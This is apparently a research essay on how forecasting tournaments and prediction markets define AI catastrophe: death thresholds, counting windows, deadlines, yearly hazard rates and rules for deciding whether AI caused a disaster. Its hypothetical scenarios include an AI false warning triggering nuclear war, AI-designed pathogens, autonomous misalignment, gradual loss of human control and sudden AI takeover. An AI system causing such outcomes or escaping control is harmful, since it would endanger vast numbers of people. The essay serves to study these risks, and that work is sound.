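The UN projects 63.6 million deaths in 2026, or 7.667 per 1,000 people, which implies a population of 8.30 billion. For 2026 to 2030, it projects 329 million deaths and 664 million births. The five-year death total is slightly more than five times the 2026 figure because annual deaths are rising.

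Write N for the starting population, B for births, D for ordinary deaths and d for ordinary deaths among babies born within the window. The extra deaths needed are then:

- All deaths: 0.1N − (D − d)
- Excess deaths: 0.1N
- Net fall: 0.1N + B − D

The remaining unknown is d. *All countries* (2026), from France's national demographic institute (INED), gives 41.9 infant deaths per 1,000 births in Africa and 19.7 in Asia. Combined with the birth rates, these figures imply about 3.3 million infant deaths a year on those two continents, or roughly 17 million worldwide over five years.

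The all-deaths reading requires 830 − (329 − 17) = 518 million extra deaths. The excess-deaths reading requires 830 million, and the net-fall reading requires 830 + 664 − 329 = 1,165 million. A disaster with 600 million extra deaths would meet LEAP's literal wording but fall 230 million short on the excess-deaths reading and 565 million short on Metaculus's net-fall reading.

The effect on forecasts is smaller. The XPT's AI forecasts imply tail exponents of 0.6 to 0.75, so switching from the net-fall reading to the all-deaths reading would multiply the probability by 1.6 to 1.8. For nuclear war, where the exponent was 1.7, the factor would be about four.

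The number of people a disaster kills can also differ from the number of excess deaths over five years. Suppose a disaster killed 830 million randomly chosen people on the first day of the five years. About 31 million of them would have died within that period anyway, so there would be only about 800 million excess deaths. The disaster would meet AIRO's definition but fail a strict excess-deaths test. The gap between the two counts would be wider if the disaster mainly killed old people.

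The readings also differ in what a judge has to measure. A net fall requires two population totals, and the all-deaths reading requires an estimate of how many of the original people are still alive. The excess-deaths reading requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the disaster. That reading probably matches what most people mean by an event that kills a tenth of humanity, but it is the hardest to check.

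### If births fall during the crisis

The net-fall figure of 1.17 billion assumes that births continue as projected. Each birth that doesn't happen lowers the required number of extra deaths by almost one. If births fell by a quarter over the five years, about 1.0 billion extra deaths would be enough. If they fell by half, the figure would be 0.84 billion, close to that for the excess-deaths reading. With no births at all, it would be 0.52 billion, the same as for the all-deaths reading, because everyone alive at the end would have been alive at the start.

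Some fall in births is unavoidable, since the dead have no more children. If a disaster struck all ages equally on the first day, and the survivors had children and died at the usual rates, it would need to kill 1.12 billion people to reach the 10% threshold. Halving births would take far more disruption than that. In the UN series, world births have not fallen by more than 4% in any year since 1950, although no disaster in that period came near the threshold. Many women already pregnant when the disaster struck would still give birth, and a disaster in the fifth year could hardly affect births in the first four.

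A sudden disaster might also need fewer deaths to qualify, because the Metaculus series allows the population to fall over five years or less. A judge could therefore compare the population just before the disaster with the population a year later. Births exceed deaths by only 69 million in an ordinary year, so about 900 million extra deaths would be enough. The figure of 1.17 billion applies when the judge has to compare populations five years apart, for example because the deaths are spread over the whole period.

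### The same wording in the 2090s

Many of these questions run to 2100, when the population will be larger and much older. The UN's 2024 projections, summarised in IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, show it peaking at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falling slightly. The UN also expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

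The table repeats the calculation for 2095 to 2099, the last full five years before the Metaculus question closes. It gives figures in millions, and also shows the extra deaths as a share of the starting population. The all-deaths figure for the 2090s allows for about 7 million deaths among babies born during those five years, assuming infant mortality keeps falling.

| | 2026–2030 | 2095–2099 |
|---|---|---|
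| Starting population | 8,300 | 10,236 |
| Ordinary deaths | 329 | 610 |
| Births | 664 | 557 |
| Extra deaths needed: all deaths | 520 (6.3%) | 420 (4.1%) |
| Extra deaths needed: excess deaths | 830 (10%) | 1,024 (10%) |
| Extra deaths needed: net fall | 1,165 (14.0%) | 970 (9.5%) |

If all deaths count, the share of humanity that a disaster must kill to meet the threshold falls by about a third as the population ages, because more people die of ordinary causes each year. A disaster that caused extra deaths equal to 5% of the population would not meet LEAP's literal wording in the late 2020s but would in the late 2090s.

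The net-fall reading changes even more over time. In the late 2020s it is the hardest of the three to meet because the population is growing. The UN projects that deaths will overtake births in 2084. After that, ordinary decline would contribute to the fall, so the net-fall reading would require fewer extra deaths than the excess-deaths reading.

Medical progress could reverse part of this drift. If new treatments halved ordinary deaths from 2095 to 2099, the all-deaths reading would require about 720 million extra deaths instead of 420 million. Forecasters who expect AI to transform medicine should therefore expect this reading to require more extra deaths, even if they also think powerful AI makes catastrophe more likely.

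### Whether low fertility alone could be enough

World population may peak well before the 2080s. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts the peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 (2026) in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*. They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any. If they are right, the net-fall reading will become easier to meet than the excess-deaths reading almost three decades earlier than the UN projections imply.

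A population that falls by 10% in five years shrinks by about 2.1% a year, far faster than in any of these projections. For 2095 to 2099, the UN figures imply a total fall of 0.5%. In Europe, where deaths already outnumber births, INED's rates for 2026 are 11.4 deaths and 8.3 births per 1,000 people. Without migration, those rates would reduce the population by about 1.5% in five years.

If nobody had a child from 2026 onwards, the world's population would fall by less than 4% by the end of 2030. Based on the UN's projected deaths, it would not fall by 10% within a five-year period until roughly the late 2060s, when the remaining people would be much older.

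Very low fertility could meet the threshold if it lasted long enough. When fertility and death rates stay constant for generations, a population eventually grows or shrinks at a steady annual rate of roughly

r ≈ ln(F / 2.1) / 30,

where F is the number of children per woman, 2.1 is the number needed to replace the parents' generation and 30 is the length of a generation in years. For a population to shrink by 2.1% a year, F has to be about 1.1. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) puts the current world rate at approximately 2.2. A rough projection by age group suggests that if this rate halved immediately and stayed there, the five-year fall would approach 10% only in the late 2090s. Before 2100, then, low fertility can make a net-fall threshold easier to reach but almost certainly can't reach it alone. A similar question with a deadline in 2200 would be much more exposed to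 this problem.

Question writers can exclude population declines that aren't caused by a catastrophe by specifying the cause of the fall. Manifold's *When will global population peak?* is designed for the opposite purpose, so its rules exclude a temporary drop caused by a single catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic. The title of the Metaculus question doesn't specify a cause, so a decline due entirely to low fertility would satisfy it.

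### Whether AI must cause every death

Questions about AI catastrophes can also leave unclear whether AI must have caused each death that counts. The Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's event both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related". Both phrases describe the catastrophe as a whole, so a judge could decide that AI caused the catastrophe and then count everyone who died during the window, or could count only the people whose deaths AI caused.

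Suppose that an AI-designed pathogen kills 300 million people and an unrelated war kills 250 million, while 312 million of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes. Together, these 862 million deaths are 10.4% of the starting population. On the broader reading, they count as LEAP's AI catastrophe, although the pathogen killed only 3.6% of the starting population. On the narrower reading, the AI-caused deaths are 530 million short of the 10% threshold.

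Most respondents probably had something closer to the narrower reading in mind, but their written reasons suggest that they differed on what counted as AI risk. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. The median expert attributed 67% of the century's total catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid-progress scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. These shares could change considerably if respondents had to divide the deaths within each catastrophe between AI and other causes.

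The Metaculus version has a different ambiguity, which is the baseline for the fall in population. Hadshar describes its event as a catastrophe due to an AI failure that "reduces the human population by >10%". If the baseline is the population before the failure, births offset deaths and the required toll over five years is 1.17 billion. If it is the population expected without the failure, about 8.64 billion after five years, a shortfall of 864 million is enough, and births that never happened count towards it.

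Counting only deaths that AI caused would remove most of this uncertainty. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* does this, with a threshold of 1 million deaths. It adds up deaths from incidents caused by different AI systems within 365 days, and excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was merely a tool. Deaths from strokes and unrelated wars can't count, but someone has to establish AI's role in a million deaths.

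## The counting window and the deadline

A disaster can kill enough people to meet a 10% threshold and still not count if the deaths are too spread out or come too late. The counting window limits the period over which deaths can be added up, and the deadline is the last date on which a death can count.

### Slow deaths and short windows

If a disaster's deaths are spread evenly over D years, a window of W years includes W/D of them. A disaster that kills 20% of humanity over twenty years kills only 5% in any five, so it never reaches a threshold of 10% in five years. To reach that threshold at a steady pace, a disaster has to kill 2% of humanity a year. At today's population that is about 166 million people, or 2.6 times the current annual deaths from all causes.

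Few disasters kill at a steady pace, so how the deaths are spread over time matters too. The table compares five disasters that each kill 20% of humanity within twenty years. For each, it gives the largest share of the original population that dies within a single window, ignoring births and ordinary deaths.

| Pattern of deaths | One-year window | Five-year window | 25-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
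| All in the first year | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Death rate halves every two years | 5.9% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Death rate climbs for ten years, then falls for ten | 2.0% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Four one-year waves of 5%, starting six years apart | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Even | 1% | 5% | 20% |

With a 10% threshold, only the sudden disaster qualifies under a one-year window. Under a five-year window, the disaster that starts fast and fades also qualifies, and under a 25-year window all five do.

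A long window is a problem if ordinary deaths count, as they do on a literal reading of LEAP's wording. In a window longer than about 13 years, ordinary deaths alone would exceed 10% of the population, and the question would resolve "yes" even without a catastrophe. A question with a 25-year window has to count excess deaths or a fall in population instead.

Even at a threshold of 1 million deaths, the one-year window in Samotsvety's forecasts can exclude disasters that kill millions over a longer period. One forecaster noted that the World Health Organization expects climate change to cause 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050. At that rate, climate change would kill a million people every four years without meeting the threshold. Another forecaster cited an estimate of 3 million excess deaths in Russia over the ten years after the Soviet collapse, an average of 300,000 a year.

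### Climate change and slow AI catastrophes

The XPT's organisers asked no questions about catastrophe or extinction from climate change. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament report's explanation that the impacts would be "too slow-moving" to kill 10% of humans within five years. Climate experts had also told the organisers in pilot interviews that they thought extinction from climate change extremely unlikely. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists climate change among the long-term risks that participants discussed.

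Given the definition, leaving out climate change was reasonable. But readers who see forecasts for AI and nuclear war and none for climate may assume that forecasters thought the danger negligible. Samotsvety, which used a lower threshold, gave climate change a 2.5% chance of killing more than a million people in one of the next ten years, slightly more than the 2.2% it gave biological weapons.

AI stayed in the tournament, and the five-year window applied to it too, so forecasters who followed the wording had to leave out any AI catastrophe that would kill slowly. Suppose AI put so many people out of work that billions could no longer afford enough food or medical care, and the world's death rate doubled for forty years. At 2026 rates, this would cause about 64 million extra deaths a year, or 2.5 billion in total, but it would not meet the 10% threshold under any of the three readings. Excess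 deaths in each five-year window would equal only about 4% of the population, and total deaths, including ordinary ones, would stay below 8%. The population wouldn't fall either, because 132 million births a year would still slightly outnumber 127 million deaths.

Whether other scenarios count could depend on how quickly they kill people. Some XPT participants imagined AI systems lethally cooling the planet, which would count if it took three years but might not if it took a century. A series of AI-assisted wars a decade apart, each killing 3% of humanity, would not count however long it continued. A gradual loss of human control that killed few people at first would not count either. The window does little to exclude engineered pandemics, nuclear wars or a sudden takeover by AI.

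How much this matters depends on how quickly AI catastrophes would unfold. *Things usually end slowly* argues that extinctions and collapses of civilisations have usually taken a very long time, so anyone who expects a rapid existential catastrophe needs strong reasons. The post acknowledges that these may be the wrong comparisons for AI, and that fast-spreading pathogens or rapid gains in computing could be strong enough reasons. If its general argument holds for AI, forecasts with a five-year window leave out a large part of the danger. A forecast of 1% could then come from someone who thinks AI is safe or from someone who expects it to kill a great many people over fifty years.

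### From deadlines to yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines are hard to compare directly, since a longer period gives any danger more chances to strike. A hazard rate removes the effect of the period's length. It is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without the event is exp(−hT), and the chance that the event happens is

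p = 1 − exp(−hT).

Some researchers ask for a yearly rate directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. At these two rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 3% or 14% over ten years, and 20% or 68% over 75 years.

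A hazard rate has to count the number of disasters that start, because a single disaster can kill people over several years. Samotsvety found 12 years in the past century in which a pandemic killed at least the equivalent of about 1 million people today, but those years belonged to four separate episodes. Four starts in a hundred years imply a 34% chance of a new one within a decade, whereas treating all 12 years as starts would give 72%.

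To find the average rate between two deadlines, t₁ and t₂, from the forecasts p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

h = ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

For AIRO's forecasts of 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050, h is ln(0.9953 / 0.94) / 20, or about 0.29% a year. The next table applies the formula to the main forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. Each group's first interval starts when the group finished forecasting, which was October 2022 for the XPT, June 2026 for LEAP and September 2026 for AIRO.

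| Forecast | Yearly rate to end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| XPT AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AIRO models | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

The two LEAP scenarios come from separate forecasts in the same survey. Besides the 2050 figures, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 with rapid progress.

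Almost all of the difference between LEAP's main forecasts of a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2100 comes from the length of the period, though the first sounds like near-dismissal and the second like serious concern. If the yearly rate stayed at 0.066% throughout, the chance would be 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, close to the experts' forecasts of 2% and 5%. The XPT's superforecasters, by contrast, expected the yearly risk to become about thirty times greater after 2030.

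AIRO's forecasts also rise steeply. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its models gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the rate must average about 0.14% a year over the remaining three years or so. The rate then doubles in the following two decades. The forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves. When each model assumed that the leading AI system's score on a capabilities index in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast, the group's estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

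*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* provides a rough benchmark, based on deaths from wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. It puts the rate of disasters that kill 1% of humanity within a decade at about 2% a year since 1500. From a curve fitted to the data, it estimates 0.2% a year for disasters that kill 10%. AIRO's rate for AI alone from 2031 to 2050 is higher than this 0.2% estimate for all causes combined, while LEAP's is less than half of it. The benchmark counts deaths over up to ten years, so a five-year window would lower it.

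LEAP's smaller event has a much steadier rate than AIRO's catastrophe. Experts who assumed the event would happen gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. These chances, applied to their 62% forecast for 2050, imply a rate of 3% to 5% a year throughout.

### Why the yearly rates are only approximate

These calculations treat a panel's medians as if they were one person's forecasts, but the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100. Suppose one person gives 1% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, another gives 5% and 6%, and a third gives 10% and 11%. The medians are 5% and 11%, which imply a rate of 0.13% a year after 2050, but the second and third people's own forecasts each imply only about 0.02% a year. Researchers could avoid this problem by converting each person's forecasts to a yearly rate and then taking the median.

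Rounding also matters, since people tend to answer in round numbers. If LEAP's 2% could mean anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, and its 5% anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, the rate after 2050 could be between 0.04% and 0.08% a year, and the rate for 2031 to 2050 between 0.06% and 0.11%. These ranges overlap, so LEAP's figures are weak evidence that experts expect the danger to peak before 2050.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, had similar problems with the XPT's forecasts for engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. The domain experts' medians implied yearly probabilities of 0.18% to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. Clancy warned that most changes between periods were small compared with the uncertainty in the medians, and that the panel had only 14 biosecurity experts. He also built a pessimistic series from round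 numbers near the experts' 90th percentile: 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After some adjustments, its yearly rate fell from about 0.75% to 0.34% and then rose to 0.64%. This dip and recovery most likely comes from reading three round numbers off a chart, since hardly anyone would predict it.

Even an accurate average rate can mislead, because it can fall without the world getting safer. A forecaster might think there is a 15% chance that advanced AI is dangerous and an 85% chance that it is harmless. If it is dangerous, it has a constant 2.4% chance of causing a catastrophe each year from 2031. Starting from AIRO's 0.47% by 2030, this forecaster would give 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, the same figures as AIRO's models. The average rate falls by half after 2050 only because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI was harmless all along.

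An average over a long interval can also hide a sudden change. Clancy fitted the superforecasters' forecasts for engineered pathogens with a rate of 0.04% a year that doubles around 2038, when his model has the technology becoming widely available. The forecasts don't determine that date, and he found that dates from 2030 to 2041 gave similar rates. For AI, if AIRO's yearly rate stayed at 0.11% until 2040, it would have to rise to about 0.46% for the following decade to match the 6% forecast for 2050.

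### Disasters that cross the deadline

Suppose a disaster begins on the first day of 2049 and kills 4% of humanity a year for five years. It has killed 8% by the end of 2050 and 20% by the end of 2053. A question that requires 10% of humanity to have died by the end of 2050 resolves "no", while the same question with a deadline in 2100 resolves "yes". Forecasters who gave a low probability for 2050 would receive good scores even though a disaster that would kill a fifth of humanity had already begun.

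This problem affects short deadlines most. If every AI catastrophe took two years to kill 10% of humanity, it would have to start by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. That would cut the time available after LEAP's survey by 44%, from 4.6 years to about 2.6. For the 2100 deadline, the same delay removes less than 3%. If respondents took this into account, their forecasts would imply a rate of 0.12% a year before 2029, rather than the 0.066% in the table. LEAP's yearly rate would then fall from each interval to the next, without the small peak between 2031 and 2050.

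LEAP's question has a 2030 deadline and counts deaths over a five-year period, but a five-year period that began when the survey closed would not end until June 2031. A judge would have to use a period that began earlier, such as the calendar years 2026 to 2030, or accept a shorter one. The choice hardly matters for a sudden disaster, but it could change how the question resolves if the disaster is slower or close to the threshold.

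Question writers can deal with disasters that cross the deadline in at least three ways, none of them entirely satisfactory:

- Require the deaths to reach the threshold before the deadline. This is the simplest rule, but it excludes disasters that are already under way.
- Require the counting window to open before the deadline. A 2050 question might then stay open until late 2055, and could come out "yes" because of a pandemic that began in 2054.
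- Require the disaster to start before the deadline. This fits what most people mean by a catastrophe "by 2050", but the judge has to date the start. For an AI system that spent years acquiring influence before anyone died, that date would be open to argument.

Whichever rule applies, a question can resolve "yes" as soon as the deaths pass the threshold, but it can't resolve "no" until the counting window ends. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), the Metaculus question about a net fall, closes on 1 January 2100 and is scheduled to resolve the next day. Demographers will not have finished estimating the population for the last months of 2099 by then, so if a disaster happened that year, a judge would have to postpone the resolution or guess.

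### Fixed and sliding periods

Because the Metaculus question allows any five-year period, a judge can choose the five years with the largest fall. A question could instead use fixed periods, such as 2026 to 2030 and 2031 to 2035. Fixed periods are easier to check against annual statistics, but they can split a disaster in two. If 12% of humanity died evenly over 2030 and 2031, only 6% would die in each period, and neither would reach 10%.

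Fixed five-year periods would miss about 27% of two-year disasters of that size if their starting dates were random. They would always catch a disaster that killed 20% or more of the population in less than five years, because at least half the deaths would fall in one period. The choice of window therefore matters mainly for disasters not far above the threshold.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues avoids the problem because it covers harm over a single period, 2025 to 2030, so the counting window and the deadline coincide. AIRO's questions about cumulative harm from AI incidents have no separate window either. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2050 gives a disaster more time to begin and small incidents more time to accumulate. Converting those forecasts into a hazard rate would be misleading because they don't describe a single event that might strike in any year.

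### Which year's population

A percentage threshold also needs a date for measuring the population. The XPT's question on engineered pathogens, which Clancy quotes, used people "alive at the beginning of the period", as LEAP does. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* divides deaths by the population at the start of each disaster, while Samotsvety used the population expected in 2029, the middle of its ten-year period. For a sudden disaster in the near future, these choices give almost the same answer. For a disaster in the 2090s, using today's population instead of the larger population expected then would lower the required death toll by about a fifth. With the tail exponents implied by the XPT's AI forecasts, that would raise the probability by a factor of only 1.13 to 1.17.

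Whether a slow disaster counts as a catastrophe can depend on whether the threshold is a fixed number of deaths or a share of the people alive when the window opens. Suppose all 8.3 billion people died at an even pace over a hundred years, with no births or other deaths. Each five-year period would contain 415 million deaths, so a fixed threshold of 830 million would never be met, even though humanity went extinct. A threshold of 10% of the people alive when the window opens would first be met in the window opening after fifty years, when 4.15 billion people remained.

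## Rules for deciding whether AI was the cause

A judge who has counted enough deaths to meet a question's threshold still has to decide whether AI caused them. Forecasting projects use different rules for this, and the choice of rule matters most when people and AI systems both contributed to the disaster.

Suppose an AI early-warning system reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening. Commanders trust the report and launch their own missiles within minutes. The war kills 3% of humanity. Smoke then blocks sunlight, trade collapses, and famine kills another 9% over the next two years. About 1 billion people have died, which meets a definition of catastrophe that requires 10% of humanity to die within five years, but it is debatable whether this was an AI catastrophe.

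### The wording of the rules

The XPT had the most explicit rule among the large panels. Its definition of AI-caused extinction required AI to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. The definition covered events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" substantial involvement of AI in the year before the event. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reused this definition.

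The one-year limit could exclude a slow extinction. An AI system might release something that takes three years to kill almost everyone. The release would fall outside the limit if "the event" means the moment when fewer than 5,000 people remain, but within it if the event begins with the first deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO also uses the term "proximate cause", but a forecaster who uses its ordinary legal meaning may exclude disasters that the XPT's definition would include. LEAP's phrase, "directly caused by AI", suggests a short chain of events. A disaster would presumably qualify if an AI system launched missiles itself, but might not if the system's false warning persuaded people to launch them.

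Metaculus's Ragnarök series counts a catastrophe as an AI "failure-mode" if it results "principally from the deployment" of AI systems. Because of the word "principally", a judge has to rank the causes. The false-warning war would count only if the AI system ranked above the commanders, the missiles and the political crisis.

Metaculus' questions about smaller disasters have a narrower rule. For example, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly and excludes disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system.

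Several Manifold users have written more detailed rules. The question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts an incident only if it is a direct consequence of an AI system's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without AI. It excludes disasters in which people merely used AI as a tool. The question's creator, Oleg Eterevsky, explained in the comments that he would count a disaster if a person told an AI system to cause it and left the planning to the system, but not if the system only helped with research. He would count a bomb that terrorists built with ChatGPT if ChatGPT had invented a more powerful design, but not if they could have found the design in a manual.

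Eterevsky would annul the question for any year with a borderline incident and no clear one. A commenter asked him to resolve such cases to a percentage instead, so that traders would keep some of their profits. He was willing to consider 50%, but thought that more precise percentages would be too subjective. He also said that an incident would clearly count if people had failed to carry out the checks on an AI system that their contract required. Metaculus would probably exclude the same incident because it involved negligence.

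The system also has to be a fairly advanced AI model, so an ordinary software bug doesn't count. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. A resulting war would have resembled the one described above in almost every respect, but no AI rule would have covered it.

Other Manifold markets depend on fault or blame. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, copied from a set of questions by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, requires AI to be the primary cause and suggests treating this as legal or moral fault. For example, if a bridge designed by an AI system collapses, the deaths count if nobody reviewed the design, but if a human engineer approved it, the fault lies with the engineer.

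Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* can resolve "yes" only if an official report or an article in a major news outlet identifies AI as a primary cause of the deaths. The AI system must also have had a direct operational role, for example by telling people that it was "safe to proceed". The market's creator said that deaths from self-driving cars could add up to the threshold even if the cars were safer than human drivers. If such cars killed 1,000 people on journeys in which human drivers would have killed 5,000, the market could resolve "yes" although AI had prevented 4,000 deaths.

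The rogue-AI market on Manifold, which has a threshold of 1 million deaths, requires behaviour that the system's operators could not reasonably have predicted. Deaths don't count if the operators knew about the risk and ignored it. Thorough research documenting a danger in advance therefore makes a disaster of that kind less likely to count.

Samotsvety's categories overlap, so the false-warning war would count as both an AI disaster and a war, though one of the group's forecasters was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI category. Samotsvety's 16 probabilities add up to about 98%, but the sum is a poor measure of the total risk because a third world war counts both in its own category and as a war.

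### But-for causes

Something is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test, a judge imagines the same world without the AI system. If the commanders would have had no reason to launch without the false warning, the warning was a but-for cause of the war and therefore of the famine.

The answer is less clear if a war was likely anyway. Suppose the two countries would have gone to war a week later over a disputed border. The warning was a but-for cause of a war on that particular day, but not of a war that year. A judge needs to know how closely the outcome without the warning must match the real one to count as the same, and the XPT's definition doesn't specify this.

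The test fails when two causes coincide and either alone would have been enough. Suppose a spy's mistaken report of an attack reached the commanders at the same moment as the AI warning, and either message would have made them launch. Removing either message alone would not have prevented the war, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

American courts have long dealt with this problem. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have done the same damage. A forecasting question could borrow this rule, although forecasters might disagree about what counts as substantial.

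A but-for test can also be far too broad. If it covers failures to act, AI counts as a cause of any nuclear war that a better AI system would have prevented, even if the war involved no AI. The XPT avoided this by requiring AI's "substantial involvement".

### Proximate cause in law

Almost every event has a great many but-for causes. The false-warning war would not have happened without the invention of missiles or the births of the commanders' parents. Courts therefore also require proximate cause before they hold someone liable. They commonly ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct and whether someone else's later act broke the causal chain.

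Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe is partly a policy choice. In his dissent in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), Judge William Andrews wrote that the law stops tracing consequences at some point because of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice. Two competent judges can therefore agree on all the facts of a disaster but disagree about its proximate cause.

In the false-warning war, the commanders' decision probably wouldn't break the chain of causation. The warning system existed to inform such decisions, so a launch was a foreseeable result of a false alarm. Famine is also a foreseeable result of nuclear war. A deliberate crime is more likely to break the chain, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent that kind of crime.

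These rules are for deciding whether a person or company should pay for harm. An AI system has no legal duties, so a judge would have to decide whose conduct to examine. How foreseeable the harm was could depend on whether the judge examined the developer, the armed forces that bought the system or the officer on duty.

### The Halpern–Pearl account

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal account of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. Their account represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how some depend on others. For the war with two messages, write A for the AI warning, S for the spy's report and W for the war. Each is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the equation is

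W = max(A, S).

In reality, A, S and W are all 1. Changing A to 0 leaves W at 1, so the warning fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl let the judge change other variables first, within limits. If the judge sets S to 0, changing A from 1 to 0 also changes W to 0, so A is a cause of the war. By the same reasoning, S is also a cause.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the judge may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Under this version, the two messages together are the cause, and neither is a cause alone. An attribution rule that referred to "the Halpern–Pearl definition" would therefore need to specify which version.

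Both versions work well when one cause acts before the other can. If the commanders launched because of the AI warning before anyone had read the spy's report, the but-for test still fails, since they would have launched after reading the report. But a judge can hold fixed the fact that nobody had read it. There would then have been no launch without the AI warning, so the warning is the cause and the report isn't.

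Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause makes a difference. Each of the two simultaneous messages scores 1/2. The measure is less helpful for interpreting words such as "principally", because in the original scenario, with no spy, the AI warning and the commanders' decision to launch both score 1.

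### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists often have to assign causes to groups of deaths instead of single events. The attributable fraction is the share of deaths among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

AF = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁,

where R₁ is the death rate with the exposure and R₀ is the rate without it.

These fractions can add up to more than 100%. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published lung-cancer death rates for American men. The yearly rates per 100,000 were about 11 for men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 58 for asbestos alone, 123 for smoking alone and 602 for both. Among men exposed to both, removing smoking would have lowered the rate from 602 to 58, so about 90% of the deaths were attributable to smoking. Removing asbestos would have lowered it to 123, so about 80% were attributable to asbestos. The total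 is 170% because many deaths required both exposures and are counted in both percentages.

The same thing happens in the false-warning war. Nobody would have died without the AI warning, so it accounts for 100% of the deaths. The commanders' decision also accounts for 100%. If larger food reserves could have prevented the famine, the lack of reserves accounts for 75%. The three shares add up to 275%, even though each is correct.

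Attributable fractions are also useful when nobody knows exactly what started a war. Suppose AI warning systems had raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1%. If a war then broke out for unknown reasons, the attributable fraction would be 50%. The XPT's definition would exclude the war, because without AI it would have been half as likely, not "extremely unlikely". If AI had raised the yearly chance from 0.05% to 1%, the fraction would be 95%, and the case for counting the war would be much stronger.

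The attributable fraction can understate how often an exposure played a part. If AI merely brought forward wars that would have happened later in the same period, the number of wars would stay the same and the fraction would be zero.

### Two disasters under each rule

Rules that require an AI malfunction exclude deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, however many people die. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that misuse may begin with such a system. They distinguish harmful human use from autonomous misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), organisational failure and competitive pressure to deploy AI.

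Suppose people use an AI system to carry out an attack that kills 12% of humanity. The system does what they ask, and they could not have succeeded without it. The table shows how each rule would probably apply to this attack and to the false-warning war. It covers only cause and ignores differences in thresholds and deadlines.

| Rule | War after a false AI warning | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
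| XPT: would not have happened but for AI | Yes, if there would otherwise have been no war | Yes |
| AIRO: AI as proximate cause | Probably yes | Unclear, because a deliberate crime may break the chain |
| LEAP: directly caused by AI | Unclear, because people ordered the launch | Unclear, because people chose the attack |
| Metaculus catastrophe: principally from AI deployment | Depends on how the judge ranks the causes | Unclear, because the AI system did not fail |
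| Metaculus smaller disasters: AI malfunction | Yes, unless negligence was to blame | No |
| Manifold, $1 billion: AI more than a tool | Probably yes | Yes if the AI planned the attack, no if it only assisted, annulled in between |
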